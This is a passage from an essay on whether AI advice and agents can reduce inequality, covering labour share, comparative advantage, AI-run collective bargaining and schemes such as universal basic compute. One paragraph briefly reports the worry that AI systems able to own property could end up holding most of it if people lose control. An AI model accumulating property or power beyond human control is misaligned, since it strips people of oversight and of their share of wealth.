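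Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. If total income grew from 100 to 300 while workers' share fell from 60% to 30%, their income would rise from 60 to 90, but capital owners' income would rise from 40 to 210. Workers could buy more of whatever became plentiful, but they would do worse when bidding against owners for the same house or hiring lawyers against them.

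Another reply is that people will go on paying for things because a person does them. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* lists the preference for dealing with other people, local knowledge that AI systems lack, and the need for somebody to be legally responsible. In a later essay, Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, used a formula for a person's satisfaction to show how strong this effect could be:

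u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made things, and L is the quantity of things that only people can provide, such as live concerts. Machine-made things can give this person up to 10 units of satisfaction, and concerts at most 1. Suppose that L stays at 1 and that prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers. Labour then gets about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People eventually have so many machine-made things that they spend almost all their money on concerts.

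Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall, because other things will stay valuable too. Some, like natural beaches, are scarce. Others are what he calls contest goods, such as legal and military services, whose value depends on having more than a rival. If judges decide cases on the evidence once both sides have spent enough, further legal spending becomes useless. But if the largest army always wins, states may spend an ever larger part of their income on weapons, which machines would make. Both the winner and the value of human work would then depend partly on how decisive an advantage is.

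Some economists also argue from comparative advantage, the principle that people can earn a living by doing whatever they are least bad at, even if a rival does everything better. A forum essay, *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, rejects this, arguing that sufficiently cheap and capable AI would push wages towards zero. If an agent does a day's bookkeeping for $2, nobody will pay a person much more than that. The principle protects wages only while computing power is scarce enough that its owners would rather use it for something else, and even then wages may not cover food and rent.

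Other critics, such as the blogger Zvi, think the debate overlooks bigger dangers. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi points out that Trammell and Patel assume people keep control of AI systems and property rights survive, and that AI systems able to own property might end up with most of it. That problem does not arise in the question of equal access, where the adviser is assumed to be honest and to own nothing. Zvi also sees little harm in other people owning galaxies if everyone can live very well, but accepts that people have good reason to fear inequality because wealth leads to power.

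### Agents that organise the many

Allies may be easier to get than money. The tenant's landlord is a company that already acts as a single organization, while its 400 tenants are strangers with no agreement to act together. If organizing became easy, the tenants could also act as a group.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier makes the fullest case that good enough advice could supply the missing resources. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier thinks that personal AI agents could do most of this in seconds. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could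 form a coalition, which he calls a "digital union", and name one price for all of them.

Because a few residents might hold out for absurd sums, Krier suggests that each person privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. Software would then turn these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Asking for too much would risk losing the deal and would not raise the person's own payment, because everyone gets the same amount.

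Residents with little money would still sell cheaply. Suppose a poor district and a rich one each have 10,000 residents, who would accept 300 each in the poor district and 3,000 each in the rich one. The factory's owner would have to pay 3 million in the poor district and 30 million in the rich one, and so would build in the poor one. A polluter would probably have gone there anyway, and the residents now get 3 million. But the price depends on how badly they need money as well as how much they mind the smoke. Krier recognises this problem, giving the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights because he needs cash. He adds that somebody must first decide whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air. If the factory has the right, the residents would have to pay its owner to stop. For community decisions, he proposes a second mode of negotiation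 in which everyone's vote counts equally regardless of wealth.

The stronger side can also use easy bargaining to divide its opponents. Suppose agents for the 100 tenants who were each offered 1,500 for a claim worth 2,500 signed an agreement to go to court together if at least 80 joined. The landlord's agent could offer 21 members 2,600 each to leave, and the agreement would collapse. If the other 79 then settled for 1,500 each, the landlord would pay about 173,000 instead of 250,000. The tenants' adviser would see this coming and suggest a rule that members must share any private offer with the rest, but somebody would have to enforce that rule against people who badly need the money.

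One reader commented on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, that a person with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules, so a world of contracts might favour the rich. Another expected bottlenecks, because suppliers often have no interest in using computing power to bargain with consumers. Krier's answer to the worry about cost is that legal work worth $10,000 today might soon cost pennies, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That may come true of basic agents, but Anthropic's trial market suggested that small differences between agents can affect prices without the losers noticing.

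There is little evidence yet on how this would work among real people. Obadia (2026) set out a British public research programme for agents that find partners, negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial in which an agent helps people at a shared event meet, arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. Those people presumably wish each other well, but a tenant can't count on a landlord's goodwill.

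### Votes, strikes and numbers

The many have some resources that the few lack. Votes are the clearest example, because a rich person has only one. If advice made everyone's political effort twice as effective, a 60% majority would still be a 60% majority. Equal advice preserves shares here too, but the many hold the larger share. An adviser could also tell voters which policies would help them, and AI agents could help them agree on a few demands.

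Rich people can turn money into political influence through campaigns, lobbying and threats to invest elsewhere. According to Trammell and Patel, full automation would make such threats stronger. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests it all in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. But they also argue that a democracy could tax more heavily after automation, because it would no longer need to reward people for working hard.

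A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case in which AI and robots end the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this extreme case unlikely. If the risk is real, an adviser serving both sides would tell employers to wait, but its best advice to workers may be to use their bargaining power while they have it, for example by striking for a permanent share in the company instead of higher wages.

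Large populations have also had power because governments needed soldiers and feared revolts. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep a say even without being useful, because many may still be able to do damage. In a comment on their essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that such threats would mostly endanger other people, not a state that runs on machines. If the threats did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people around. Kulveit's objection seems right, so elections and laws are a safer basis for ordinary people's power, provided that people secure them before their work stops mattering.

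### What would have to be shared besides advice

If advice alone does not bring in the missing resources, people would have to share some of those resources too. There are proposals for sharing four kinds.

Computing power is the missing resource closest to advice. In 2024 Sam Altman proposed a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a slice of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. An equal allowance would narrow the ratio between rich and poor users' computing power. The main difficulty is that people behind on rent would sell their slices, mostly to people who already had more. Without resale, a slice would be worth little to anyone who had no use for it. Weeks adds in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind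 could make citizens dependent on companies.

To give the public a share of capital, Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI laboratory to put half of its stock into a public fund. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that such plans leave the shares with the government and do not explain how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive any money from it. OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 include a fund that would pay the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. That would give citizens an income but no say in what the companies do. Trammell and Patel think that only spreading the ownership of capital would spread power, and they favour a progressive tax on capital to do it. Albrecht replies that workers would bear much of that tax as long as their work still mattered. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and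 the tax takes half the return, machines have to earn 10% before anyone builds them, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

Krier suggests vouchers for agents, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, with generous credits for matters such as health care and democratic decisions, and none for parking disputes. But in a contest, the richer side could raise its own spending whenever a government raised the value of the voucher.

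Legal help is the only one of the four resources that some tenants already receive, as in New York City, but there are too few legal aid lawyers for everyone. Krier proposes guaranteed AI advocates, on the model of public defenders. These would cost far less than lawyers but could not replace them in the courtroom unless courts changed their rules on who may speak for a tenant.
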